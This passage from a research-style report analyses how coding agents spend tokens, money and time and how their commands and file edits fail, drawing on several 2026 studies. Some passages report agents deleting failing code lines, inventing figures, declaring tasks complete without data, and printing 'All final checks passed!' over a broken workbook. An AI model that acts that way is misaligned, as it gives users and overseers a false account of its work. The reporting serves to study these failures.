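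Most text-only turns come from people who also have the agent use tools. About 7.6% of Copilot users, or 240,000 people, never had the agent use a tool during the week, and they had a median of two turns each. They would have needed an average of about 79 turns each to account for all 19 million text-only turns.

TraceLab has at least as many text-only turns. At least a quarter of its user requests led to no tool call, and the median request led to two. The mean was 10.8 because a few requests led to very long runs. Copilot also had some very long runs, with 21 or more tool calls in a tenth of turns.

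The 20.2% is a share of turns. The text-only share of model replies is smaller, because a long turn has many replies that request tools and normally only one that closes the turn. Users' messages directly prompted 13% of Copilot's model calls, and the agent's loop prompted the other 87%. Each turn has one user-prompted call and usually one closing message, so roughly one reply in eight closes a turn. Nearly all the rest request a tool, and some of those also include a sentence or two for the user.

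### Tokens read and written

The median Copilot model call has a prompt of 68,000 tokens and produces 247 output tokens. In 88% of calls, the model writes fewer than 1,000 tokens. The prompt is much longer than the output because it contains the whole conversation, while each reply usually contains only the next tool call.

Copilot's telemetry leaves out reasoning tokens, so the model writes more than the 247 tokens recorded. TraceLab includes them, and its median is still only 214 tokens per step. In total, models in TraceLab read 294 tokens for every one they generated. For Codex, 41% of the generated tokens were reasoning, and the other 59% were messages, commands and code combined.

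Conversation history makes up 48% of the average Copilot prompt, and messages from tool calls make up another 28%. The system prompt, which contains the harness's general instructions, accounts for 14%. Instructions from the repository and other context make up the remaining 10%.

Tool results are the main source of new text in a session. Zhu and colleagues estimated how many tokens each step added that the model had not already seen or written. Over the whole trace, steps that followed a tool result added 398 million such tokens, and steps that followed a user message added 32 million. The models generated 187 million tokens, so tools returned about two tokens for every one that a model wrote.

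### Conflicting totals in the Copilot study

Liu and colleagues give conflicting figures for the median Copilot turn. Their summary table lists 4.5 model calls, 4 tool calls and 227,600 prompt tokens, while their text gives 3 model calls, 3 tool calls and 160,200 prompt tokens. The gap is proportionally wider for generated tokens, at 1,900 in the table and 265 in the text.

The figures may differ because the table averages the turns within each session and then takes the median session, while the text takes the median over all turns. A median of 4.5 is odd for a whole-number count over millions of turns, and the matching chart has sessions on its axis. Liu and colleagues do not give this explanation, however, and either set of figures could be wrong.

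The token totals are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 95 trillion tokens, but the dataset table lists 44.9 trillion prompt tokens and 39.3 billion generated tokens, less than half as many in total. The figure for generated tokens is too low given the study's median of 247 per model call, which implies at least 94 billion across the 761 million calls.

These conflicts affect estimates of how much work Copilot does in a typical turn. They do not change each tool's share of calls. The model also reads hundreds of tokens for each one it writes, whichever total is correct.

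### Where the money goes

Rereading earlier context accounts for most of the cost. AI companies can store the processed form of a prompt's opening, called a cache, and charge about a tenth of the normal price for that part when the next prompt begins the same way. Zhu and colleagues priced every step in TraceLab at the providers' public rates. Tokens read from the cache made up 59.5% of the total cost, newly processed input 29.2% and generated tokens 11.2%.

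Generated tokens have the highest price per token. At the rates Zhu and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 costs $30 per million generated tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. But the models read 281 cached tokens for every token they generated, so cached tokens cost more in total, even though each generated token costs 50 or 60 times as much.

At GPT-5.5's rates, a 50-token test command costs $0.0015 to write. If it prints 10,000 tokens of output, reading them for the first time costs $0.05, and each later step that still has them in the prompt adds $0.005. After 20 more steps, the output has cost $0.15, or 100 times as much as the command.

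Much of the newly processed input, which accounts for 29.2% of the bill, is also old context. The cache expires when a session sits idle, often within minutes, and the model must then process the old conversation again at full price in the next step. Zhu and colleagues estimate that only 19% of the newly processed tokens were new to the session. If all of these tokens cost the same, about 83% of the total bill would be for context that the model had already processed at least once.

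The median session costs $0.61, but the mean is $9.70 because in a few very long sessions the agent rereads a large context many times. The same failed command costs more in a long session than in a short one, since each extra step makes the agent reread everything before that step.

### Where the time goes

Coding agents spend most of their session time waiting for the user. In the median Copilot session with more than one turn, gaps between turns take up 80.1% of the elapsed time, model calls 13.7% and tools 2.0%. In TraceLab, waiting for the user accounts for 92.3% of all session time, mostly because some people leave sessions open for hours or days.

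With waiting time excluded, the split between model calls and tools differs between Copilot and TraceLab. In single-turn Copilot sessions that used both, model calls take a median of 87.7% of the time. In TraceLab, tools account for 59.8% of the total time agents spent responding to requests, and model calls for 41.0%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the two can overlap. Calls that lasted more than a minute make up about 4% of TraceLab's tool calls but 85% of its tool time.

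These findings are compatible. The 85% is a share of tool time alone, so it does not show whether tools take more time than the model. The Copilot percentages describe a typical session, whereas the TraceLab percentages are shares of all the hours added together, and a few very slow commands can make up most of that total without affecting the typical session.

Suppose ten sessions each have one minute of model calls. Nine use tools for two seconds, and the tenth runs a build for 20 minutes. The model takes 97% of the active time in the median session, but tools take 67% of the active time across all ten.

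In TraceLab, the median request has 28.8 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time, but mean tool time is longer than mean model time, at 2.5 minutes against 1.7 minutes. Copilot's tool calls also vary widely in length, with a median of 166 milliseconds and a mean of 16.7 seconds. Copilot makes about as many tool calls as model calls, and its median model call takes 5.3 seconds, so tools may account for a large share of its total time as well.

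Short tool calls tend to add little to the user's wait, because Copilot can run a tool while a model call is still in progress. For groups of tool calls that finish within half a second, over 99% of the running time overlaps with a model call. For groups that last more than 30 seconds, 95% of the time falls outside any model call, and the user has to wait for it.

Commands and builds make up 22% of Copilot's tool calls but take about 92% of its tool time, calculated by multiplying mean call times by the number of calls. The mean terminal command takes 68 seconds and the mean build 78 seconds. Reading a file usually takes tens of milliseconds, and the median edit takes between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds.

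A breakdown by tool name would assign much of Codex's running time to the wrong tool. Of the 342 hours that Codex reported, `write_stdin` calls account for 304, while `exec_command`, which starts the commands, accounts for only 34.

Calls of more than a minute take 61% of tool time in Codex and 92% in Claude Code. Codex may only seem to have fewer long calls because it splits one slow command into several waits. The Claude Code figure may also be too high, since it can include waits for the user's approval.

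## How command execution fails and what a failure costs

The harness passes the model's command to a shell, which works out which program to start and with which arguments, and then the program runs. A command can fail at any of these steps, and the error often shows which one.

| Where it fails | Example | What usually comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, before the command runs | A malformed tool call, or a command that the user or a safety rule blocks | An error or rejection message and no exit code |
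| Shell, reading the string | A quotation mark with no partner | A syntax error, usually exit code 2 |
| Shell, starting the program | `python` on a machine that has only `python3` | Exit code 127, or 126 if the file exists but the agent may not run it |
| Program, during its work | A wrong path, a compile error or a failing test | A code that the program sets, often 1 or 2 |
| Program, never finishing | A command that waits for a password | Nothing until the harness stops it |
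| Harness, after the command | A fault in handling the output | Anything, including a zero |

### Quotation marks inside commands

In a shell, a single quotation mark starts a piece of text that runs to the next single quotation mark. If a model writes `echo 'Joe's Diner'`, the apostrophe in "Joe's" ends the text early, and the final mark opens a second piece that never closes. A shell that receives the command on its own stops with a syntax error. In an open terminal session, the shell treats the command as unfinished and waits for the rest, so the agent gets no result until a time limit ends the wait.

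An attempted repair can do more damage than the original error. An agent might double the apostrophe in a shell command because the database language SQL requires this for apostrophes inside text. But `echo 'Joe''s Diner'` prints `Joes Diner`, because the shell joins the two quoted pieces and drops the marks between them. The exit code is zero, so the log shows a success despite the wrong name.

Quoting gets harder when one command contains another. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents operated Android phones entirely through typed commands. To change a record on the phone, an agent may have to write text that passes through the computer's shell, the phone's shell and a database program, each with its own rules for quotation marks.

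Gu and colleagues compared agents that had only a shell with agents that also had four tools, for querying databases, reading files, writing files and finding files. The tools issue the same kind of phone commands but handle the quotation marks automatically. The table shows results on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 everyday phone tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, shell only | Success, with the tools | Change in cost |
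|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Terminus-2 | 48.9% | 63.2% | −28.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, mini-swe-agent | 49.7% | 61.5% | −23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mini-swe-agent | 69.5% | 70.7% | −13.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, mini-swe-agent | 57.2% | 58.3% | +0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 71.8% | 71.8% | +3.3% |

Gu and colleagues give quoting as one reason for these gains and illustrate it with two pairs of Codex runs. In one pair, the agent failed the task without the tools and completed it with them. In the other, the shell-only agent needed repeated attempts to make an edit containing a single quotation mark, while the agent with the tools did not.

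Two pairs of runs cannot show how much of the 14-point gain came from quoting. With the tools, the share of Codex's unsuccessful runs in which it gave up too early also fell from 26% to 12%, which could be because it made fewer quoting errors or because it had simpler tools. Gu and colleagues conclude that the value of such tools depends on how strong the model is. But MiniMax M2.7 was also well behind the Claude models and gained almost nothing, so the weakness may be particular to GPT-5.3 Codex.

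### Missing programs, wrong paths and refused permissions

The clearest breakdown of causes comes from a study of agents that do office work. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks on a real operating system with working calendar, email, notes and reminder applications. They ran 11 models on these tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. The agents still did most of their work through the shell.

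| Kind of tool | Share of calls | Main causes of its failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 79.8% | Errors in the command or script (53.3%), missing files or other resources (27.3%) |
| Reading and writing files | 13.4% | Missing files or other resources (59.5%), errors inside the tool (33.3%) |
| Application state and messaging | 6.7% | Errors inside the tool (100%) |

More than half of the shell's failures therefore come from what the model wrote, and about a quarter from a wrong assumption about the machine. With a file tool, the model supplies little more than a path and some text, so the main possible error is a wrong path. Each percentage is a share of the failed calls in its row, so the figures do not show that the shell fails more often than the other tools.

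This breakdown has no separate category for permission and time-limit failures. Unless Liang and colleagues counted them under the first two causes, these are part of the remaining 19.4% of shell failures.

An agent can often get around a missing program by installing it or finding another name for it, but repeating a forbidden command gets the same refusal. Some refusals come from the test environment. In the phone study, for example, the harness blocked commands such as `adb root`, a request for full control of the device.

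### Commands that run too long

In Copilot, failed terminal commands can take far longer than successful ones. Liu and colleagues found that the 95th-percentile running time, which 95% of calls stay under, was 48 times as long for failed commands as for successful ones.

That ratio describes the slow end of the range. A mistyped program name fails within milliseconds, so the typical failed command may well be quick. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow end to long-running or stalled commands, but do not separate the two. Stalled commands would raise the ratio because they run until they reach the harness's time limit. Long builds also have more time to hit an error.

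### Failing builds and tests

A successful build in Copilot adds a median of about 60 tokens to the conversation. A failed build adds 7 to 8 times as much because compilers print a description of each error. For most tools that read or change files, Liu and colleagues found little difference in the amount of text added by successful and failed calls.

Copilot's test tool shows the reverse pattern, returning more text from successful calls than from failed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because successful runs print summaries of each test or of code coverage. But failing tests normally print a lot too, including the expected and actual values. One possible explanation is that Copilot's telemetry marks the tool as failed mainly when the tests could not start, and as successful when the tests ran, even if some failed.

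If that reading is right, the wanted failures described earlier, such as a test that reproduces a bug, would not count as errors for the test tool, but they could still count as errors when the agent runs the same tests through the terminal.

### Faults in the harness

Sometimes the model writes a correct command and the harness mishandles it. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 user bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They placed 37.6% of the bugs in the part of the harness that interprets and routes the model's tool calls, and 25% in the part that runs commands. Users most often reported API errors (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%).

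One Codex user reported that the agent displayed a file change as text instead of applying it. The result resembled GPT-OSS-120B's stray command, but Zhang and colleagues class it as a defect in the tool. In another report, Claude Code would not start on an Ubuntu machine because it did not support the installed version of Node.js, the software it ran on. The user saw only the message "node: bad option".

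Zhang and colleagues started from 6,051 closed bug reports and discarded more than a third, including duplicates, reports about obsolete versions and problems users had caused themselves. Two researchers judged the reports independently and agreed closely. However, the sample leans toward Claude Code, which supplied 61% of the reports.

The percentages are shares of bug reports, so they do not measure how often a command fails because of the harness. A frequently used feature attracts more reports than a rarely used one with the same fault. Zhang and colleagues also left out most mistakes by the model because they don't count an occasional wrong output as a bug in the tool, so their data can't show whether models or harnesses cause more failed commands. The reports end on 12 December 2025, and all three products have changed since.

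Model calls can also fail, and the harness then has to recover. About 6.4% of Copilot sessions change models partway through, mostly after errors or because the chosen model reached a usage limit. Liu and colleagues found that 36% of calls before a switch failed, compared with the usual 8%.

Switching models is expensive because the new model cannot use the old one's cache. On average, 8% of the first prompt after a switch comes from the cache, compared with 55% when the same model begins a new turn. At the GPT-5.5 prices given earlier, a typical 68,000-token prompt would cost about 32 cents after a switch and 17 cents without one.

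### How often commands fail

Copilot's tools for reading and searching succeed nearly 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues report the lowest success rates, roughly 73%, for terminal commands, builds and `edit_file`, one of the editing tools. The exact rate for each tool appears only in a chart, so the calculations below use a failure rate of 27% for all three.

Terminal commands make up 17.0% of Copilot's tool calls. In every 100 calls of all kinds, they would therefore account for about 4.6 failures:

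17.0 × 0.27 ≈ 4.6

Builds make up 4.9% of calls and would add 1.3 failures, while `edit_file` makes up 1.3% of calls and would add 0.4. The total would be about 6.3 failures per 100 calls, with 5.9 coming from commands and builds.

If no other tool ever failed, commands and builds would have a concentration ratio of 4.3, close to the maximum of 4.6 for a type with 22% of calls. But the other editing tools, which handle another 18% of calls, must fail sometimes. If they failed 5% of the time, the ratio would drop to about 3.8. Either way, Copilot's failures cluster heavily in command execution. The main uncertainty is the 73% success rate, which may describe the worst of the three tools. If terminal commands succeeded 80% of the time, they would cause 3.4 failures per 100 calls.

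The ratio would be much smaller in the other products, even with the same failure rates. Bash handles about 52% of Claude Code's calls in TraceLab, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.9. The limit is about 1.1 for Codex, where the shell handles nearly nine calls in ten, and 1.25 in STAGE-Claw.

In SyFI TraceLab, the Claude Code tools with the highest failure rates are `ExitPlanMode`, which presents a plan for the user's approval, and `AskUserQuestion`, which asks the user a question. Both fail far more often than the heavily used tools. TraceLab counts a call as failed when the harness marks its result as an error, and publishes the rate for each tool in a data file.

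Most of these errors are probably refusals. When a user rejects a plan or dismisses a question, the call doesn't return a normal result, but no software has broken. Ranking Claude Code's tools by error rate alone would put these two tools above Bash, even though they account for few calls and may be working as intended.

### The retry loop

After a tool call fails, the model reads the error and usually requests another call, perhaps to inspect a file, correct the command or try a different approach. These further calls form a retry loop. A coding agent can make dozens more model calls this way before the user types anything, whereas a chatbot whose request fails returns an error.

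Liu and colleagues show part of one such turn, which had 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. The agent reads a file, starts a build, fetches the list of errors and runs a command, which fails. It then fetches the errors again, edits a file, builds again and runs another command.

Only one of the eight tool calls shown is marked as a failure. The eight model calls took 53.5 seconds in total, while the seven successful tool calls took 1.2 seconds, so most of the time went to deciding what to do next.

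Turns of this kind make up 9.1% of all Copilot turns, with a median of 36 model calls and 34 rounds of tool calls. Most of those tool calls must succeed. Copilot turns average about 8 tool calls, and 6.3 of every 100 calls fail, which works out to about half a failed call per turn. Even if every failed call in the dataset fell in these long turns, they would average only about six failures each.

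Liu and colleagues also write that tool failures happen in 9% of turns. That appears to be the size of this group of turns, and turns spent mostly in the terminal form a separate group. The share of all turns with at least one failure is probably much higher. If each terminal command had a 27% chance of failing and failures were independent, a turn with six commands would have at least one failure 85% of the time.

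### How much of Copilot's work goes into these loops

A rough estimate of the loops' share of all model calls comes from multiplying each type of turn's share by its median number of calls. The turns with many failures contribute 0.091 × 36, or about 3.3 calls per average turn. All six types together contribute 8.3:

3.3 / 8.3 ≈ 40%

So about 9% of turns would account for roughly 40% of model calls. The estimate is rough because it uses a median in place of a mean, which is a poor substitute when a few turns are very long. It also implies 8.3 calls per turn, whereas Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.6. Their totals of 761 million model calls and 95 million turns give 8.0, which is closer to the estimate. The 6.6 comes from the same summary table as the conflicting median of 4.5, and that table may average each session first.

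Not all of that 40% is waste. Liu and colleagues say that failures can multiply the computation a turn uses by up to four, and 36 calls is four times the median of 9 in long reading turns and eight times the 4.5 they list for the median turn overall. But the comparison can't show that the failures caused the extra calls, because a hard task needs more calls even if nothing fails, and a longer turn has more chances to include a failure. Liu and colleagues also used the number of model calls to sort turns into types, so some of the difference in length comes from the sorting.

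Measuring what a failure costs would require comparing similar turns on similar tasks, with and without the failure. The phone study comes closer, since the same model attempted the same tasks with and without tools that prevent some failures. The savings for GPT-5.3 Codex were 23% and 28%, well short of a fourfold difference, although the tools would not have prevented every failure.

### What an extra call costs

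The error message is a small part of what a failed command costs. At GPT-5.5's prices, reading the extra 400 or so tokens from a typical failed build costs about a fifth of a cent, plus a fiftieth of a cent each time the model rereads them. Rereading the rest of the conversation on every additional call costs more.

In the turns with many failures, each model call reads more than 80,000 tokens. Once a turn is under way, about 93% of a Copilot prompt comes from the cache. At GPT-5.5's prices, one such call costs about 6.5 cents before the model writes anything. A turn with 36 such calls costs about $2.35, compared with $0.59 for a turn with 9. The extra 27 calls would also take more than two minutes at Copilot's median of 5.3 seconds each.

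These figures are illustrative, since Copilot users work with at least 27 models at different prices. They also leave out the cost of long build logs, which can run far past the median, and of compaction, which a long loop brings closer. The median compaction takes 22% of a turn's running time and removes 73% of the prompt. The model must then process most of the shortened prompt at full price.

### Repeated requests and deleted lines

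Retries don't always bring new information. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Human bankers needed five hours per task on average. The agents worked largely through code, and 97% of their steps involved a tool call or running a program. Tasks took up to 539 model calls.

In one run, an agent powered by GPT-5.4 requested the same company filing more than ten times. Each time, the tool returned a message that the file was unavailable, with a suggestion to use another tool that lists the available filings. The agent never used that other tool and declared the task complete without the data. Each identical request would have cost about as much as a useful one.

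Lau and colleagues sorted the failures in the GPT-5.4 agent's runs into four groups:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | 41% | A script crashes, and the agent deletes the line that caused the crash |
| Reasoning | 27% | The agent adds cost savings to revenue |
| Finding data | 18% | The agent gives up, or repeats a request that cannot succeed |
| Invented data | 13% | The agent fills a gap with a made-up figure |

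The first group contains most of the failures that would appear in a log as failed commands. It also includes errors that disappear because the agent removes the failing line instead of fixing it. As with deleted test checks, the log then shows a clean recovery, although the spreadsheet may lack whatever the line was supposed to calculate.

The harness can also add time without improving the result. Lau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took 1,771 seconds per task in the OpenHands harness and 977 in OpenCode, with average scores of 54.5 and 56.1 out of 100. They link the longer running times to additional model calls. Claude Opus 4.6 took almost exactly the same time in both harnesses.

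### Describing an action and carrying it out

STAGE-Claw directly tests how much harder it is for agents to act than to write. Liang and colleagues made a second version of each task, in which the agent described in text the changes it would make to the calendar, email and other applications instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.8 out of 100 on the original tasks and 66.7 on the text version. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 59.7 and 64.6.

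The gap averages about six points, but it is much larger in a few cases. Liang and colleagues compared text and execution for two models on 40 tasks, making 80 comparisons. They attribute the gap in seven of these to a failure in execution, and in those the text version scored 77 points higher on average. In another 13, the changes the agent made to the real applications scored an average of 14 points lower than the changes it described in text.

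The main experiment ran each model once per task. If the text version did the same, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, and a second attempt might have succeeded in some of the seven cases. Most of these problems could have occurred without a failed call. Liang and colleagues found a "tool failure" in 95.4% of all unsuccessful runs, but they use the term for changes to an application that were missing, incomplete or sent to the wrong place. An agent that never tries to create a required calendar entry has a tool failure in this sense, even though its log contains no failed call.

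## How file edits and generated code fail

The harness may reject a file edit, which the log records as a call failure, or it may accept an edit that contains wrong code. Agents usually recover from rejections. Wrong code often produces no error, but it accounts for most failed runs on bug-fixing benchmarks.

### Three ways to change a file

Apart from running shell scripts, coding agents change files in three main ways. The first is exact string replacement. The model supplies the file's path, the passage to replace and the new passage, and the harness makes the change only if the old passage appears exactly once in the file. If the line `if year % 4 == 0:` appears in two functions, a request to replace that line alone fails, and the model has to include a neighbouring line to make the passage unique. The model must also copy the passage exactly. If it writes four spaces where the file has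 a tab, the harness finds no match.

The second way to edit a file is with a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. Codex uses this kind of format. One patch can change several places. The harness rejects the patch if the model breaks the format or if the unchanged lines do not match the file.

The third way is to rewrite the whole file. There is no old passage to match, but the model has to reproduce every line that should stay the same, and it may drop or alter some of them. Rewriting also costs more. At GPT-5.5's price for generated tokens, rewriting a 10,000-token file costs $0.30, while a 100-token replacement costs $0.003.

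| Method | What the model writes | Common reasons for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | Path, old passage, new passage | Old passage missing, present more than once, or identical to the new one |
| Patch | Removed and added lines with their surroundings | Broken format, or surroundings that do not match the file |
| Whole file | Path and full contents | Missing path or incomplete contents |

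Claude Code also rejects an edit to an existing file if the model has not read the file during the session, or if the file has changed since the model read it. This stops the agent from overwriting something the user has just typed.

Many projects automatically run a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, after each edit. According to *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, a post by the team behind Amazon's coding agent Kiro, the model then bases its next edit on the text it originally wrote, so the edit tool repeatedly fails to find the passage it is meant to replace. The post gives no rate for these failures.

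### How often harnesses reject edits

Published counts show how often edits fail more clearly than they show why. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) searched the logs of six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for failed string replacements. It also tested an editing tool that takes the name of the function or class to change instead of its text, and checks the syntax of the new code before saving it.

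| Model | Failed edits per task, exact replacement | Failed edits per task, editing by name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 12.0 |

*CODESTRUCT* names two typical causes of the failed replacements, a missing passage and a passage that occurs more than once, but counts them together. Its figures are failures per task, so they don't give the share of edits that failed. The search looked for log entries that mention the replacement tool followed by "error" or "fail", which might also match a successful edit that adds an error message to the code.

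For the three stronger models, editing by name eliminated 76% to 88% of failed edits. GPT-5-nano's edits failed more often with the new tool, but it solved 20.8 percentage points more tasks, partly because the number of tasks it finished without changing the code fell from 233 to 36.

Rejected edits seem to increase cost more than they reduce the success rate. When *CODESTRUCT* removed GPT-5-mini's tool for editing code by name but kept its tool for reading code by name, the share of tasks solved fell from 62.0% to 60.6%, and the cost of the whole run rose from $102 to $141.

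*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) looked for specific kinds of rejected edits in 4,000 runs by two harnesses and four models on the same benchmark. Edits that failed because the passage to be replaced was missing from the file were especially common in runs that didn't fix the bug, and weaker models had more editing failures. Some edits did nothing because the old and new passages were identical. In the most extreme example, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral tried and failed 183 times to replace text in one file, stopping only when it reached its cost limit.

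In other cases the harness rejects the request before it looks at the file. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examined runs in Pi, an open-source coding agent, in which a trigger tied to file edits never fired. In 136 of these runs, the agent still changed an existing Python file. Of those, 125 contained the same error, which suggests that the model had sent text where the editing tool expected a structured object. In one run on a Django bug, three edits failed with this error, and the agent then edited the file through the shell with `sed -i`. The proportion doesn't show how often edits fail in Pi, because the study selected only runs in which the trigger hadn't fired.

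How often file operations fail relative to terminal commands varies widely between harnesses. In the investment banking tasks of Lau and colleagues, file operations failed in 0.3% of calls and terminal commands in 11.0%. The terminal handled 43.8% of calls, so its concentration ratio was at most about 2.2. In Copilot, by contrast, `edit_file` fails roughly as often as a terminal command.

### An output limit that looks like a tool failure

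Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, found that writing files failed more often than running commands. They had 24 models build spreadsheets that estimate what a company is worth. The harness offered two tools, a shell called `run_bash` and `write_file`, which writes text to a file. Across 1,152 runs, the models made 23,186 calls, and 2,009 of them (8.7%) returned an error. The error rate was 12.5% for `write_file` and 7.9% for the shell. Dividing each by the overall rate gives the concentration ratios:

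`write_file`: 12.5 / 8.7 ≈ 1.4

`run_bash`: 7.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.9

Most of the `write_file` failures began with the model's text. The harness let a model generate at most 16,384 tokens per reply, and tool calls count toward that limit. The failure develops like this:

1. The model starts a `write_file` call whose arguments are a path and a very long script.
2. It reaches 16,384 tokens in the middle of the script, and generation stops.
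3. The arguments are incomplete, so the harness cannot read any of them, including the path.
4. The tool returns an error about a missing path, and the log records a failed `write_file` call.

Lu and colleagues counted 317 `write_file` calls with no path. The published rates imply about 480 failed calls in total, so the output limit explains about two thirds of them. The rest match the 163 cases in which the harness refused to write outside the task's folder. If the 317 calls had succeeded, `write_file` would have failed about 4% of the time, roughly half as often as the shell.

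The same limit also left 150 shell commands empty, but most shell errors were Python exceptions, which occur when a running script hits a problem it cannot handle. The most common was `NameError`, which means the code uses an undefined name. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to models writing scripts in chunks, where a later chunk relies on something an earlier chunk was supposed to define.

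The shell's 7.9% error rate is too low, because most archived logs keep only the first 300 characters of each result and an error message can come later. In the runs with full logs, checking only the first 300 characters found 84.4% of Python exceptions. If that held throughout, the shell's error rate would be about 9% and the ratio for `write_file` would fall to about 1.3.

How well a model recovers depends partly on the harness's error message. When a command was cut off in an early trial, the harness reported only that the command was empty, and the model repeated the same oversized call for about 16 turns. Lu and colleagues then changed the message to state the limit and suggest smaller pieces. The new message appeared in 131 of the main runs, and 109 of those still produced a workbook. `write_file` had no such message. In one run, Doubao 2.1-pro sent the same `write_file` call with no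 path six times in a row, used 89% of its output on these attempts, and ran out of time without delivering anything.

The limit affected models unevenly. DeepSeek v4-pro had at least one command cut off in 44 of its 48 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 had no commands cut off. A table of tool error rates would therefore penalise models that write long scripts in one go, and raising the limit would change the ranking even if the tools stayed the same.

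### Code that goes in cleanly and is wrong

An agent can repair every error it sees and still deliver something unusable. In one run by Lu and colleagues, Step 3.7 Flash was building a workbook for the retailer TJX. It twice used a font style without importing it, and corrected the mistake both times. Its own check then printed "All final checks passed!", but the workbook contained 14 Excel errors that made rows in all three financial statements unreadable, and it failed 13 of 22 automatic checks. In another run, Qwen3 Coder fixed a misspelled function name and declared the work complete, but its memo recommended the shares with "a target price of per share", omitting the number.

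Across the 24 models, Lu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's error rate and its score (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.21). With so few models, the test could easily miss a moderate link.

The same split between visible and invisible errors appears on coding benchmarks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes an agent that produced 495 patches for SWE-bench Verified, of which 494 applied cleanly. Of the 126 tasks it failed to solve, 115 (91.3%) had a patch that applied cleanly but did not fix the bug, and six more had a patch that broke a previously passing test.

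Two other studies recorded whether the agent had edited the right place. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs in a specialised programming language for business software. For *EviACT* (2026), two people read 200 failed runs of a repair agent that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Outcome of failed runs | *BC-Bench* (176 runs) | *EviACT* (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Code did not build, or patch was malformed | 5.7% | 0% |
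| Edit in the wrong place | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Edit in the right place, wrong code | 44.3% | 39.0% |
| Partial repair | Not separated | 13.5% |
| Ran out of time or budget | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Malformed patches are rare at the end of a run because a rejected edit or a syntax error produces a message, and the agent has many chances to try again before it submits. A wrong fix produces a message only if some test exercises it, and the tests that decide the result on these benchmarks are hidden from the agent.

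The *BC-Bench* figures for location are approximate because the paper treats an edit as misplaced if it does not overlap the reference solution, and a bug can sometimes be fixed in more than one place. A failed run whose edit was counted as misplaced might have chosen a sensible file and then written the wrong code there.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and traced 56.9% of the failures, 914 runs, to the quality of the edit. In 39.7% of those, the agent reached the right code and often edited it, but its final patch abandoned or broke its earlier progress. Another 17.6% changed the correct file but the wrong function. A fixed rule classified the runs by comparing their edits with the reference solution, so it could misclassify a sound but unusual approach.

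### What static checks find in Kiro

Hidden tests are rarely available outside benchmarks, but static analysers can find some errors by reading the code without running it. They report problems such as a missing module or a number where the program needs text. Editors use the same tools to underline mistakes as a programmer types.

Amazon's coding editor Kiro lets the model call these analysers while it works. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?*, published in August 2026, analyses about 1.5 million conversations by Amazon staff between January and June 2026. Seven Claude models called the checking tool 406,000 times. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model called it at least once, and the average number of errors in the files it checked.

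| Model | Conversations with a check | Errors per checked file | Errors per source file | Errors per test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 7.7% | 3.01 | 2.20 | 7.31 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 2.90 | 2.26 | 9.13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 1.29 | 1.08 | 3.56 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.6% | 1.74 | 1.35 | 5.98 |
| Opus 4.6 | 22.3% | 1.21 | 0.96 | 3.64 |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 1.82 | 1.40 | 4.62 |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 1.21 | 0.81 | 6.00 |

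Even the model that checked its work most often did so in fewer than a quarter of conversations. The error counts therefore cover only the files that the models checked. A model that checks mainly when there are signs of a problem will have a higher average error count than one that checks everything, even if both write equally good code.

The most common error for every model was the unresolved import, where the code refers to a module that the analyser cannot find. It made up about a third of errors for most models and 57.6% for Opus 4.7. The model may have invented some of these modules, but the same message appears when a real module isn't installed on the machine, so the count mixes bad code with incomplete setup.

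Test files averaged 3.3 to 7.4 times as many errors per file as source files. Kiro attributes the gap to the libraries that tests rely on, such as those that imitate other parts of a program. It calls test files the dominant source of errors, which is true per file but not in total. The averages in the table imply that test files were only about 8% to 16% of the checked files and contained between a quarter and two fifths of the errors.

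Error rates also vary with the programming language. For Opus 4.6, 26.7% of checked Java files had at least one error, compared with 4.0% of Python files and 1.6% of JavaScript files. Java's rules let an analyser catch many mistakes before the program runs that would appear only at runtime in Python or JavaScript.

Kiro is an Amazon product, and outsiders cannot check the data. Kiro acknowledges that the analysers miss logic errors and that part of the improvement may come from changes to the harness rather than better models. The apparent trend across versions also depends on few calls for most of the models. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 made at least 96% of the analysed calls, and the other four models, including the earliest and latest Sonnet versions in the data, made the remaining 4% or less.

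### Errors that the agent's own tests caught

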